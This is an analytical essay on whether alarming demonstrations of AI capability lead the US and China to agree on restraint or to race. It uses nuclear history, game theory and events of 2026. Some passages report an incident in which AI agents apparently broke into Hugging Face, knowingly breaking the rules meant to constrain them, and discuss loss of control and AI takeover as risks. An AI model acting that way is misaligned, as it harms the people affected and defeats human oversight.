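# Can demonstrations of dangerous capability bring rival states to cooperate on AI?

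## What a demonstration of capability tells a rival state

A state seldom knows how far a rival has got with a new technology. It learns from budgets, spies and events such as weapon tests, product launches and accidents that reach the news. A capability demonstration is any event that shows a rival what a technology can do. Scholars of nuclear weapons have long asked how rivals respond to such demonstrations. The question has returned with AI because the two countries with the strongest AI industries, the United States and China, are also military rivals. Some researchers expect that a demonstration that is alarming enough will push both countries towards limits on AI, while others expect it to make them speed up.

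The first of these outcomes is a restraint agreement, in which rivals limit what they build, test or use. Hotlines and dialogues may be useful, but they do not count because they limit nothing. China Books Review's *Before parity* reports that the Biden administration secured a commitment that only humans would control nuclear weapons, and that the one official American-Chinese dialogue on AI in those years took place in Switzerland. The commitment just meets the definition because it restricts one use of AI, but the dialogue does not meet it.

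The other outcome is a race, in which rivals speed up development because each fears the other will get ahead. Two countries that invest heavily in AI to improve their hospitals and factories are not racing in this sense, however fast they go. Many writers use the word more loosely. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from the research organisation RAND and the University of Pennsylvania, has no common definition of it. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reports that scholars tend to reject the label "arms race" for AI competition as a whole because AI is a general-purpose technology, though they accept that the competition could include an arms race in military applications.

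Sources disagree on whether the United States and China are already racing. The Associated Press, in *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026), described both as racing to build stronger models while voicing concern about them. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung write in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) that a race narrative is firmly in place in Washington, but that China does not yet appear bent on reaching superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. Xiao Qian, of Tsinghua University in Beijing, thinks talk of a race is itself pushing the two countries into a cycle of mistrust. Officials who see a demonstration will therefore already have a view of the race through which to interpret it.

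### Displays, accidents and exposed secrets

A deliberate display is a demonstration that the owner of a capability stages for an audience. In 2026 the American company Anthropic gave selected institutions limited access to its model Mythos, which set off a rush to patch weaknesses in software. The audience need not be a foreign government. Anthropic's was institutions with software to defend, but officials in Beijing could also draw conclusions from the display.

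A state chooses which capabilities to display, and often has reasons to show nothing. In *Conceal or Reveal?*, Green and Long explain that revealing a secret military capability can bring political advantage, while hiding it protects its usefulness in war. States also use some displays to mislead. In *Selective Disclosure*, Mahnken lists among the motives for disclosure the hope that a competitor will waste resources countering something it only half understands. A rival therefore has good reason to discount what it sees, unless the display is a costly signal, an act that a state with other intentions or abilities would find too burdensome to imitate.

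Accidents are less open to this suspicion because nobody arranges them. One example is the 2026 hacking incident involving OpenAI's AI agents and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. Rendall and colleagues cite the investigations of this incident as evidence that AI systems knowingly break the rules meant to constrain them.

A leak about a secret capability also serves as a demonstration, showing a rival both that the capability exists and that someone wanted to hide it. Katzke and Futerman (2024) point out in *The Manhattan Trap* that even the Manhattan Project, the wartime American programme to build the atomic bomb, leaked key information to the Soviet Union.

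### What a rival may conclude

A rival state can draw at least four conclusions from a single demonstration: that the capability is possible, that its owner is ahead, that the owner may use it against the rival, and that it endangers everyone. These conclusions favor different responses, and the rival may not draw the one the owner intended.

A demonstration can help convince a rival state that superintelligence is possible. Rendall and colleagues think that policymakers without concrete evidence are likely to dismiss it as science fiction. They expect this complacency to make states underestimate the risk of losing control of AI, but also to make them less likely to attack a rival's programme before it succeeds. A convincing demonstration would end the complacency and both of its effects. It could also encourage racing. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues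 (2026) modelled two states choosing between racing and pausing, and found that states have more reason to race when they are confident that the technology is within reach.

When a demonstration suggests that the capability's owner is ahead, or closer than anyone thought, a rival may overlook what else the demonstration shows. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released r1, a model that matched recent American ones at reasoning. DeepSeek was still behind, but Washington was alarmed at how small the gap had become. *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025) describes something of a panic in the United States, where President Trump spoke of a "wake-up call" and many people urged the government to make sure the country won. Goldstein and Salib themselves thought that the rational response was collaboration.

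That distance is hard to measure in AI. Analysts can count missile silos in satellite images, but Sarah Kreps points out in the collection by Kreps and colleagues that AI progress lies in datasets, private code and computing clusters, which outsiders struggle to assess. A rival's analysts may give a single vivid event more weight than it deserves because they have so little other evidence.

Whether the owner might use the capability against its rival depends on much besides the demonstration. Katzke and Futerman quote Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who wants a coalition of democracies to use AI for "robust military superiority", and they argue that such statements give Chinese and Russian leaders clear reason to worry about their security. An official in Beijing who has read that statement will interpret a new American model with it in mind. This fear can affect what a state does even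 if it is mistaken. James Fearon, another contributor to the volume by Kreps and colleagues, doubts that even very advanced AI would let a state disarm a well-prepared nuclear opponent. Karl Mueller replies in effect that this may not help, because leaders act on what they believe about a technology, and a state that expects a disarming strike may attack first to prevent it.

The remaining conclusion a rival can draw is that the danger is shared, meaning that the harm would strike both states whoever caused it, as radioactive fallout would. In AI, the shared danger is loss of control, when a system pursues aims that nobody intended and people can no longer stop it. Advocates of restraint hope a rival will draw this conclusion, but a demonstration seldom supports it alone. An AI agent that breaks into an outside company's computers during its work is evidence of poor control, but also evidence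 that the agent can break into computers. A security ministry might be more interested in that ability than in the poor control.

### The security dilemma and two games

Even states with no wish to attack anyone can end up in a race. The political scientist Robert Jervis gave the standard account in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), which says that a security dilemma exists when many of the steps a state takes to make itself safer make others less safe. Britain needed a navy strong enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but any navy that strong could also raid another country's coast and cut off its trade. With no world government to enforce promises, a cautious neighbour builds ships of its own, and the first state then takes those ships as proof of hostility. Kreps expects the dilemma to be more severe in AI because states cannot easily check one another's capabilities.

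Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, offers two models of this situation. The first is the prisoner's dilemma, which RAND researchers developed in the 1950s, according to RAND's *The Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (2025). Two arrested partners in crime can each betray the other or keep silent. Each does better by betraying, whatever the other does, so both betray and end up worse off than if both had kept silent. Applied to technology, the model implies that each state should race whether or not its rival does.

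Officials reasoned this way before anyone had a name for it. Jervis quotes a British army memorandum of 1903 about railways near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. If only one of Britain and Russia built a line, that country gained. If both built, the advantages cancelled out and the money was wasted, but Britain was still better off than if Russia had built alone. The memorandum therefore favoured building, without mentioning the fourth possibility, that neither side would build.

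The other story is the stag hunt, from Rousseau. A group of hunters can trap a stag if everyone stays at his post. If one leaves to catch a rabbit, he eats the rabbit and the rest go hungry. Unlike the prisoners, the hunters have no underlying conflict of interest, since each prefers a share of the stag to a rabbit. A hunter leaves his post only because he suspects that someone else will. Game theorists call an outcome stable, or an equilibrium, when no one gains by changing only his own choice. The prisoner's dilemma has one equilibrium, mutual betrayal, while the stag hunt has two, one in which everyone hunts the stag and one in which everyone chases rabbits.

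Researchers disagree about which game describes the AI race. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, takes one side, and a forum post called *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* takes the other. Katzke and Futerman favor the stag hunt, which they call a trust dilemma. In their illustration, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race, while a state that races alone gets 2 and one that holds back alone gets 0. Their conclusion follows from these assumed payoffs, since a state that would get 2 from winning and 10 from joint restraint hardly needs persuading to prefer restraint. They justify the low value for winning by pointing to the dangers of a race, including war and loss of control. The disagreement is therefore about payoffs, and a demonstration can change how leaders perceive them.

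*The Theory of Games and the Problem of International Cooperation* argues that both games are usually inadequate models of conflict without a world government. Jervis gives one reason for caution, which is that the prisoner's dilemma forces betrayal only when it is played once. Cooperation can be worthwhile for rivals who expect to keep meeting indefinitely. How far this applies to AI depends on whether the race can be won decisively, because the winner might never have to face its rival on equal terms again. The games are still useful for showing how a given change in beliefs alters a state's choice.

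### A worked example

Suppose two states each choose between racing and holding back. If both hold back, each gets 3, and if both race, each gets 2. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 1. Each state does better by racing whatever its rival does (4 rather than 3 if the rival holds back, 2 rather than 1 if the rival races), so this is a prisoner's dilemma.

Now a demonstration persuades both governments that racing by either or both states has a 0.3 probability of causing a disaster that leaves both with 0. Every outcome that involves racing therefore keeps only 0.7 of its value. In the last column of the table, the prize (what a state expects to gain by getting the capability first) also rises.

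| What a state does, and what its rival does | No shared danger | Disaster probability 0.3 | Disaster probability 0.3, prize raised to 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Races while the rival holds back | 4 | 2.8 | 5.6 |
| Holds back with the rival | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Races against a racing rival | 2 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Holds back while the rival races | 1 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

With the danger in place, racing alone is worth 2.8, less than the 3 from joint restraint, so neither side gains by breaking away and restraint can hold. But a state that faces a racer still gets 1.4 from racing and only 0.7 from holding back, so joint racing is stable too. The danger has turned the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. A bigger danger does not make joint racing unstable as long as one racer is as dangerous as two, because a state whose rival is racing then faces the same risk of disaster whether it races or holds back.

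The more likely disaster is, the less a state needs to trust its rival before holding back. At a disaster probability of 0.3, a state should hold back only if it thinks the chance that its rival will do the same is above 7/9, or about 78%. At a probability of 0.5, the threshold drops to one in three, though each side still needs some reason to expect restraint from the other.

Suppose next that the same demonstration raises the prize from 4 to 8, because a capability powerful enough to cause a disaster also looks worth having. Racing alone is now worth 0.7 × 8 = 5.6, which is more than 3, so restraint fails even though both governments think disaster is as likely as before. In general, restraint can hold only if the prize multiplied by the chance of escaping disaster is less than 3. The probability of disaster must therefore be above 1/4 when the prize is 4, and above 5/8 when it is 8.

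A demonstration changes a rival state's beliefs about both the prize and the shared danger, and the outcome depends on which belief changes more. Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue in *Against racing to AGI* (2025) that cooperation is far from unrealistic if the leading nations come to understand the risks of a race. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, finds that adding shared catastrophic risks to a model of the race could create conditions for cooperation. The example is consistent with both papers, provided the demonstration raises the rival's estimate of the danger at least as much as its estimate of the prize.

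The thresholds depend on how bad the disaster is. A value of 0 makes it only slightly worse than holding back alone, which is a mild view of losing control of a superintelligence. If the disaster is valued at −10 instead, restraint becomes possible at any probability above 1/14 (about 7%) with a prize of 4, and above 5/18 (about 28%) with a prize of 8. Roussel and colleagues also let the cost of disaster exceed the value of winning, and assume that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. In this simpler game, a 15% risk would be enough for restraint with the smaller prize but not with the larger one, so a larger prize can still cancel the effect of a worse disaster.

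A demonstration can also make losing look worse. If leaders conclude that a state which holds back alone will be at the winner's mercy, the payoff for holding back alone falls from 1, perhaps to 0. With the original prize and a 0.3 probability of disaster, each state then needs to be seven-eighths sure that its rival will hold back before it does the same, up from seven-ninths. Jervis considered this fear of being exploited the strongest force behind the security dilemma. His example was the American debate over the hydrogen bomb, in which opponents of a crash programme thought the country could safely let the Soviet Union lead for a while, and advocates thought a Soviet lead would be catastrophic.

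Two hurried AI programmes may be much more dangerous than one. Suppose a single racer brings disaster with probability 0.2 and a pair of racers with probability 0.7. Racing alone is then worth 3.2, joint restraint 3, holding back alone 0.8 and joint racing 0.6. Each state wants to race only if the other holds back. Game theorists call this "chicken", after the contest in which two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses. Jervis warned that this game can arise when mutual defection would be very bad for both sides, and that each side then tries to look immovable so that the other will back down. A reckless government could then use proof of a terrible shared danger as leverage.

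All of these figures assume that the rivals are equals, and in AI the United States and China nearly are. American companies have the strongest models as of December 2026, but Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 6% in June, according to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). By October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), from the Chinese state newspaper China Daily, put the difference in performance at around 3%. The gap may widen again. Ahmed (2026) reported in late November, in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, that export controls and other American pressure could leave Chinese models up to nine months behind.

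## The case that a frightening demonstration leads to restraint

People who hope that fear will produce restraint argue that a vivid event is harder to dismiss than a warning. Officials hear many warnings, often from people with a product to sell or a cause to promote, and discount most of them. If the event happens in public, each government also knows that its rival has seen it. And if the danger threatens both, each should prefer joint restraint to a race and expect the other to prefer it too.

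It matters a good deal that the event is public. In the worked example above, even a state that believed in the danger had to be fairly sure its rival would hold back before it would do so itself. A government that learns of the danger in private has no grounds for that confidence, because it cannot tell whether its rival is also frightened.

### Three proposals from the Manhattan Project

Scientists on the Manhattan Project worked out most of this argument before the first atomic bomb exploded, though they disagreed about what would convince other countries. The Danish physicist Niels Bohr wanted to talk to them first. He learned of the project after escaping from occupied Denmark in 1943. In July 1944 he wrote a memorandum for President Roosevelt, and he later published long passages of it in his *Open Letter to the United Nations* (1950).

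Bohr thought any American lead would be temporary, while a competition in atomic weapons would threaten everyone permanently. To prevent a secret competition, states would have to open their industries and even their military preparations to one another, and none would do that without a guarantee of common security. He therefore wanted the side with the lead to raise the subject while the war still held the alliance together. Officials could begin by asking what each country would do if the physics, which was already widely known in outline, led to a weapon. Each government could then judge the others' sincerity by the concessions they offered.

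He had the Soviet Union in mind, and he had close friends among its physicists. According to an account in The New York Review of Books, he was certain that the wartime alliance would not outlast the war as things stood. In a second memorandum, of March 1945, he warned that an approach made when preparations were far advanced would look like "an attempt at coercion". The same objection applies to any plan to show a rival something frightening and then offer terms.

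In *The Roosevelt-Churchill "Tube Alloys" Deal* (1944), named after the British code word for the bomb project, Roosevelt and Churchill rejected the idea of telling the world about the work with a view to international control, and ordered enquiries into Bohr's activities. Both men were sure the bomb would be formidable, and this made them want to keep it secret. In the same document, they agreed to go on developing it together after Japan's defeat.

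Seven scientists at the Manhattan Project's Chicago laboratory, led by the physicist James Franck, proposed a deliberate display of the bomb. *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) argued that secrecy could protect the United States for only a few years, since Soviet scientists had understood the basic facts in 1940. It estimated that other nations might need three or four years to overcome the American head start (the Soviet Union tested its first bomb four years later) and eight or ten to draw level. A bigger stockpile would not make the country safe either, because a rival afraid of being outgunned might be tempted to strike first.

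Franck and his colleagues thought every country, including Russia, would dread a nuclear attack, so they concluded that the obstacle to an agreement was "only lack of mutual trust, and not lack of desire". They expected that few countries would trust an American proposal to abolish the bomb if the United States had already dropped it on Japan without warning. They preferred to explode it in a desert or on a barren island in front of representatives of all the wartime allies. America could then say, "You see what weapon we had but did not use", and offer to renounce it under international supervision.

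This display was meant to convince other countries that the weapon was terrible and that its owner could be trusted with an agreement. Holding back would have been a credible signal of good faith, since a government bent on domination would be unlikely to give up an attack that might save its own soldiers' lives. The scientists did not rule out using the bomb on Japan afterwards, but they wanted United Nations approval first, which would have given the Soviet Union a part in the decision.

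They also wanted "actual and efficient controls", because no country could stake its existence on another's signed promise. An international board might ration uranium ore, or allow unlimited production and track every pound mined. Rationing would have required less trust, but it would also have prevented countries from developing nuclear power.

*The Franck Report* made its support for a demonstration depend on the prospects for such controls. If they were poor, it said, even a harmless demonstration might be against American interests. Without an agreement, the race would begin "not later than the morning after our first demonstration", whereas rivals who could only guess whether the bomb worked would join it late and reluctantly. The report allowed that waiting might be worse if Congress and the public would not pay for further work without seeing a result, or if leaks were going to start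 the race anyway. It thus supports a demonstration by a government that has an offer ready and a fair chance of seeing it accepted, but gives little support to the idea that the demonstration itself would create that chance.

Edward Teller, another physicist on the project, hoped that the horror of the bomb's use would end war itself. Leo Szilard, who signed *The Franck Report*, wanted him to agree that the United States should not use the bomb without warning. In *Edward Teller's Reply to Szilard's Request*, Teller answered that the only hope was to get the facts before the people and convince them that the next war would be fatal, and that for this purpose "actual combat use might even be the best thing". But he saw no chance of outlawing any single weapon, because the more decisive a weapon was, the more surely states would use it. His argument therefore does not support an agreement to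 restrain a single technology.

The government asked four senior physicists, Arthur Compton, Ernest Lawrence, Robert Oppenheimer and Enrico Fermi, about the first use of the bomb. In *Recommendations on the Immediate Use of Nuclear Weapons*, dated 16 June, this Science Panel (1945) wrote that the first use should improve America's international relations, and recognised a duty to save American lives in the war with Japan. The panel advised telling Russia, France and China about the bomb beforehand and inviting suggestions on how to cooperate. But it judged a harmless display only by its effect on Japan. It could propose "no technical demonstration likely to bring an end to the war", and so saw no acceptable alternative to military use.

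That answer is reasonable, but it does not address whether a display would have helped bring the Soviet Union into an agreement. According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, the panel did think that military use might best promote peace, provided that the United States informed its allies first. The Interim Committee, which advised the government on the bomb, sided with the panel on 21 June. But a government history published by OSTI, the scientific information office of the US Department of Energy, reports that the committee wanted President Truman to tell the Soviet Union at the Potsdam conference only that America was preparing to use a new kind of weapon. Nobody tried Franck's version, so what happened after Hiroshima is evidence about a surprise attack and only indirectly about a display with an offer attached.

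### The warning shot

A frightening demonstration in AI is usually called a "warning shot", meaning an accident or attack involving an AI system that alarms governments but leaves them able to act. Unlike Franck's display, nobody has to stage it, so a rival has less reason to suspect a trick. But nobody controls its timing, and it comes without an offer.

In *How China Thinks About AI*, Thompson (2026) sets out a common line of reasoning: America must slow down before it builds a machine that escapes human control, but it cannot do so unless China does, and China won't. Those who hope that a warning shot would lead to an agreement reply that a sufficiently frightened China might slow down. In September 2026, the economics writer Noah Smith wrote in the subtitle of *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion*: "we need to make CHINA properly scared". He wanted sceptics of the danger to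 be scared too.

Smith's account of that month supports the claim that people discount verbal warnings. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, left Google in 2023 over safety fears, and several researchers later resigned from OpenAI and Anthropic with similar warnings. Smith also cites a 2024 survey of thousands of AI researchers, in which the median estimate of the chance of human extinction or something similarly bad was between 5% and 10%. These warnings reached few people outside the field. Then Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 9 September 2026, accusing it and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives, and his post had 170 million views within a week.

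Coxon's post complicates this case because it was itself a warning in words, not a demonstration. Smith does not know why it spread so much further than the others. He suggests that people may have been reacting to an AI solution of a famous mathematical problem, to the Hugging Face attack described above, or to how much AI had obviously improved. If he is right, demonstrations made an old warning believable, and one of them, the mathematical solution, had hurt nobody. The Hugging Face attack also affected Dario Amodei, who already knew a great deal about AI. He gave it as one of his reasons for calling on the industry to slow down, along with the prospect that AI would soon improve itself without human help.

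Governments were harder to persuade. On 14 September President Trump wrote that the only guardrail the United States needed was a strong and smart president, and the same day a spokesman for China's foreign ministry called the American debate "fear-mongering" (Forlini, 2026, *Trump, Xi are unlikely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting*). Both governments had seen the same events, and each could now see the other dismiss them. In a stag hunt this is damaging even if the dismissals are insincere, because an official in either capital who was privately alarmed now had public evidence that the other side would not hold back.

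### A common danger or a dangerous owner

The weakest premise is that a frightened rival will see a danger common to all. It could as easily see a threat from the country that owns the technology. Katzke and Futerman make the best argument for the premise. They point out that if superintelligence could overpower a great power's armed forces, losing control of it would threaten the survival of the state that built it. They add that it would give a decisive advantage only if its abilities grew extremely fast, which is also when control is most likely to fail. On this view, the advantage and the shared danger come from the same property of the technology, so a demonstration could hardly raise a rival's estimate of one without the other.

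This argument supports claims about how bad a loss of control would be better than claims about how likely it is, and Katzke and Futerman take no position on the likelihood. A government that is confident in its engineers can accept that failure would be ruinous and still expect them to avoid it.

A rival that accepts Katzke and Futerman's reasoning also has a reason to attack. If superintelligence could disable a country's nuclear deterrent, that country might consider a limited attack on American data centres or chip factories, perhaps with cyber weapons, before the system was finished. Katzke and Futerman think a state can avoid a serious risk of such a war only if its rivals do not understand what is at stake, if it can hide the project, or if its rivals believe they may win. A convincing demonstration shows rivals what is at stake and makes the project harder to hide. The remaining way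 to avoid an attack is for rivals to believe they may win, which requires the close race that the demonstration was supposed to prevent.

*Against racing to AGI* lists a similar mix of five catastrophic risks. Three would harm everyone more or less regardless of who built the technology: a takeover by AI with the wrong goals, a breakdown of society under rapid change, and a gradual handover of power to machines. The other two are that someone uses an obedient AI to dominate the world, and that a country goes to war to stop a rival from getting that far. A demonstration of great capability makes all five more believable, including the two that involve an enemy.

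Some Chinese reactions in September 2026 show fear of the technology's owner. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) translates a widely read post by Liu Shengyu, a DeepSeek researcher who expected AI to match him at his own speciality within about a year. Liu was plainly unhappy about this and felt he had no choice but to join a "cruel arms race". He especially did not want Anthropic to control the most advanced AI. His response to this fear was to spread the technology by supplying such systems to everyone, openly and cheaply.

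Forlini reports that in China the calls for a slowdown came across as an American attempt to stay ahead. The suspicion had some basis. In the essay that proposed slowing down, Amodei also urged Washington not to sell China powerful AI chips or the equipment to make them (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*).

Chinese officials do worry about AI, but in September they were worried about different dangers. *AI Armageddon Looks Different From China* (Thorbecke, 2026) describes an essay by the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, who put threats to social stability, such as deepfakes and influence operations, first and cyber threats second. He did not mention human extinction. Thorbecke also describes a demonstration that matched Chen's fears. Calif, a small Californian security company, simulated a major breach of WeChat, the app on which much of Chinese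 daily life depends, and showed how AI tools could help an attacker. Criminals could use the same tools against American companies, so it is easier for both countries to regard this danger as shared. But WeChat's owner dealt with the threat by strengthening its own defences, and neither country had to give up anything.

By November at least one authoritative Chinese publication, the Communist Party's theory journal *Qiushi*, had gone further. It warned that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. jacquesthibs (2026) notes in *Trump on superintelligence* that the article did not call for slowing down, and that some may read it as the journal's own view and not a change of policy. It is still the clearest sign that people close to the Chinese leadership can come to see a shared danger, though it also shows that they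 can do so without concluding that China should hold back.

A country that is behind in AI may have little experience of the risks itself, which makes it easier to suspect that a rival's warnings are a tactic. Eric Xu, the rotating chairman of Huawei, wondered whether Chinese AI was advanced enough to run into the risks that American companies were debating, and said that China's model makers "may need to speed up their pace" (quoted in Thorbecke, 2026, *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*). Beijing would find it hard to dismiss a serious accident with a Chinese system as an American tactic, but if Xu is right, Chinese AI may have to advance a little further before such an accident can happen.

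## The case that a demonstration speeds up the race

Pessimists expect that most governments, even those frightened by a demonstration, will want to speed up, as Xu did in response to the American warnings. A demonstration proves that the technology works, alarms states that are behind, and helps people at home who already wanted more money for it. It may also persuade a rival to attack the leader's programme instead of trying to catch up.

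### Proof that it works

A government considering a new technology has to allow for the chance that nobody can build it. Suppose a programme costs 10 and would be worth 50 if it succeeded. With a one-in-ten chance of success, the expected return is 5, so the government should not start. If a rival then succeeds and the government raises its estimate to one in two, the expected return becomes 25, which is more than the cost. This is true even though the rival has not explained how it succeeded and the technology is worth no more than before. Even a state that does not fear the rival now has a reason to begin, so the rival cannot remove this effect by showing goodwill.

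The Soviet bomb programme is the usual example of a demonstration speeding up a rival, but Soviet spies had supplied much more than proof that a bomb would work. AlphaGo is an example without stolen secrets. In March 2016 this program, built by the Google-owned London company DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players of the board game Go, at least a decade earlier than experts had expected. *Scaling Artificial Intelligence for Digital Wargaming in Support of Decision-Making* (2024) reports that China's military, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), took this victory and AI's success at poker as proof that AI could be applied to wargaming, the simulated fighting in which officers practise command. A later DeepMind program, which played the video game StarCraft II, inspired one Chinese wargaming system, AlphaWar. However, DeepMind had published an account of AlphaGo's methods,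 so Chinese researchers had more to work from than proof that such a program was possible.

Smaller wars are likely to speed up military competition in AI by showing which systems work in battle, according to *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026).

### Sputnik

On 4 October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. The satellite was a harmless metal ball with a radio transmitter, but the rocket that carried it was a missile designed to deliver a nuclear warhead to the United States. Two months later, in the first American attempt to launch a satellite, the rocket exploded on the launch pad.

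The US government responded to Sputnik with money and new institutions. In 1958 it set up NASA and the defence research agency now called DARPA, and Congress passed an education act worth about $1 billion, largely to train more scientists, engineers and linguists. The budget of the National Science Foundation, which pays for university research, more than tripled in a year. The South China Morning Post's *Here’s why China may regret the Pyrrhic victory* links Sputnik to the American moon landing in 1969.

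The United States had been working on satellites and long-range missiles for years before Sputnik, so the alarm over its launch enlarged and reorganised an existing effort. People who call a later event a "Sputnik moment" often forget this.

### AlphaGo and China's 2017 plan

AlphaGo beat the world's top player, Ke Jie, in Wuzhen, China, in May 2017. In July, China's cabinet, the State Council, published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. *Deciphering China's AI Dream* (Ding, 2018) calls AlphaGo's earlier match against Lee Sedol a turning point. It cites two professors who had advised on the plan and called AlphaGo a "Sputnik moment" that made officials reconsider their AI strategy at once. The investor Kai-Fu Lee used the same phrase in a book extract published by TVO, a Canadian broadcaster.

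This testimony is weaker than it looks. Ding took the professors' account from a New York Times article, which Quartz also repeated, so several versions of the story depend on the same two people. Kai-Fu Lee ran a venture capital fund in Beijing's technology district and was describing the mood there, not what happened inside the government.

The dates do not fit an immediate change of course either. Ding's chronology includes a government robotics plan from April 2016, too soon after the first match to have originated in it. In July 2016 the government left AI off a list of 15 large research projects, then added it as the sixteenth in February 2017, which fits a slow change of mind better than an immediate one. The match against Ke Jie came after that decision, and probably too late to inspire the detailed national plan that appeared two months later.

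Chinese officials also had other reasons to act. The State Council wrote in the opening of its plan, *新一代人工智能发展规划* (2017), that the major developed countries were treating AI as a strategy for competitiveness and national security, and were rushing out their own plans. According to a Hoover Institution essay, AlphaGo contributed to China's decision, but the first steps towards an American AI strategy, at about the same time, made Beijing more afraid of falling behind. Ding considers economic benefit the main immediate motive.

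South Korea's government announced an $860 million AI fund within days of Lee's defeat. *Reproducibility via Crowdsourced Reverse Engineering* (2019) cites a Nature News headline that attributed the fund to AlphaGo "shock". South Korea is an American ally and had no military reason to fear Google. A demonstration can evidently lead a government to spend on AI without making it feel threatened, so China's spending is weak evidence that China feared a rival.

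The evidence that AlphaGo affected the Chinese military is better. In *Three Papers on the International Political Economy of AI*, Wenquan Xiao (2025) studied more than 11,000 Chinese military publications using the synthetic control method. This method estimates an event's effect by comparing the affected case with a combination of unaffected cases that closely matched it before the event. Xiao found that AlphaGo's release led to a significant increase in Chinese military publications on military AI.

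More publications do not necessarily mean more weapons, and other events could have contributed to the increase. The American military was promoting its "Third Offset" strategy, which relied on learning systems and autonomous weapons, and according to the Hoover essay, PLA strategists had followed it closely from the start. Those American plans caused some of the gap between military AI and its artificial twin, unless they affected both equally.

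Xiao also found from the military researchers' writings that they treated DeepMind's abilities as a sign of American state power. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, cite this finding as a warning that rivals may believe companies are closely linked to the American government even where few links exist. In this case, DeepMind was based in London, China blocked its owner's services, and the product played a board game.

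Some PLA officers saw AlphaGo's victory over a human champion as a reason to give machines more control. *AlphaGo and Beyond* (Kania, 2017) describes high-level seminars on the match, and strategists who took it as proof that AI could help to command forces in war. Some expected combat to become too fast for human minds, which would make it a liability to keep people involved in certain decisions. The Joint Staff Department, which is close to the top of the Chinese command, also pointed to AlphaGo's promise for command and war-gaming.

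China's plan in turn alarmed the United States. The South China Morning Post reports that people called it a Sputnik moment for Washington. The Hoover essay links American worries about China to calls for a national strategy, and the government took a large step towards one in February 2019.

### DeepSeek R1

The American reaction to DeepSeek's r1, described above, shows that the country in the lead can become alarmed too. Goldstein and Salib reconstruct the reasoning of those who wanted to race. America had seemed comfortably ahead, with four companies at the frontier and no Chinese company able to match them, but r1 suggested that China could at least catch up. The first country to build smarter-than-human AI might dominate the world permanently, so America had to move faster.

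Goldstein and Salib dispute every step. R1 matched only OpenAI's second-best model and was still far behind o3, which OpenAI had announced a few weeks earlier. American Affairs also argues that people overstated DeepSeek's technical advance. Anthropic's Dario Amodei thought R1 was roughly what to expect from a country catching up, but he still cited it as a reason to further restrict China's access to advanced chips.

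Goldstein and Salib compare the rivals to two runners in a ten-mile race in which the winner gets $50 million and the loser is shot. A runner who starts half a mile from the finish, against an opponent at the starting line, should run, but two runners who are level should agree to cancel the race. One objection is that a lead in AI may compound, because better AI helps build still better AI, so each step ahead is worth more than the last. Goldstein and Salib answer that when the rivals are level, the first steps are worth the least, and the other side can match them anyway.

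This is a good argument about what a calm government should do, but learning that a rival has caught up gives neither state a reason to expect the other to stop. Xiao's dissertation suggests a less friendly response. In his model, states often impose economic sanctions when they are about to lose their leverage. He uses the model to explain why the United States restricted chip exports as China neared technological independence.

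The effect of r1 on American policy is less clear. DeepSeek released it on 20 January 2025. The next day President Trump announced Stargate, a private plan to spend up to $500 billion on data centres. This was probably not a response to r1, since the stock market panic came six days after the announcement. In April his administration restricted sales to China of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier controls, and in July it reversed the decision.

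### Who gains at home

A demonstration also changes the balance between factions inside a government. After Sputnik, President Eisenhower knew from spy planes that the country was in less danger than the public feared, and tried to hold spending down. A panel he had appointed to study civil defence called for many more missiles and a large programme of shelters. Its secret report leaked, and leading Democrats, including John F. Kennedy, accused Eisenhower of allowing a "missile gap". By 1961 American intelligence had established that the gap was in America's favour, but the build-up continued. The United States had no intercontinental missiles in service in 1957 and 1,054 a decade later.

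Some Chinese institutions had similar reasons to welcome AlphaGo. Robin Li, the head of the search company Baidu, had called for heavy state investment in AI in 2015, a year before the match with Lee. *China's AI Agenda Advances* (The Diplomat, 2018) notes that the national plan resembles his proposal, and that Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent may have helped to shape it. In *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI* (2017), Creemers, Triolo and colleagues believe the Ministry of Science and Technology was behind the plan. The ministry was losing influence, and the plan created a new office inside it and tied AI to almost every other science programme.

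If this is how demonstrations work, their effect depends on who has a proposal ready. Defence ministries and technology companies usually have one. An agreement on restraint needs a foreign government's consent, so a budget increase is likely to pass first.

### Attacking before it is too late

A state that cannot catch up may try to stop the leader instead. James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) starts from the puzzle that war is destructive, so there ought to be some division of whatever is in dispute that both sides prefer to fighting. They may fail to agree on one because each hides or misjudges its strength, which better information would help with, but they may also fail for another reason even when both are fully informed.

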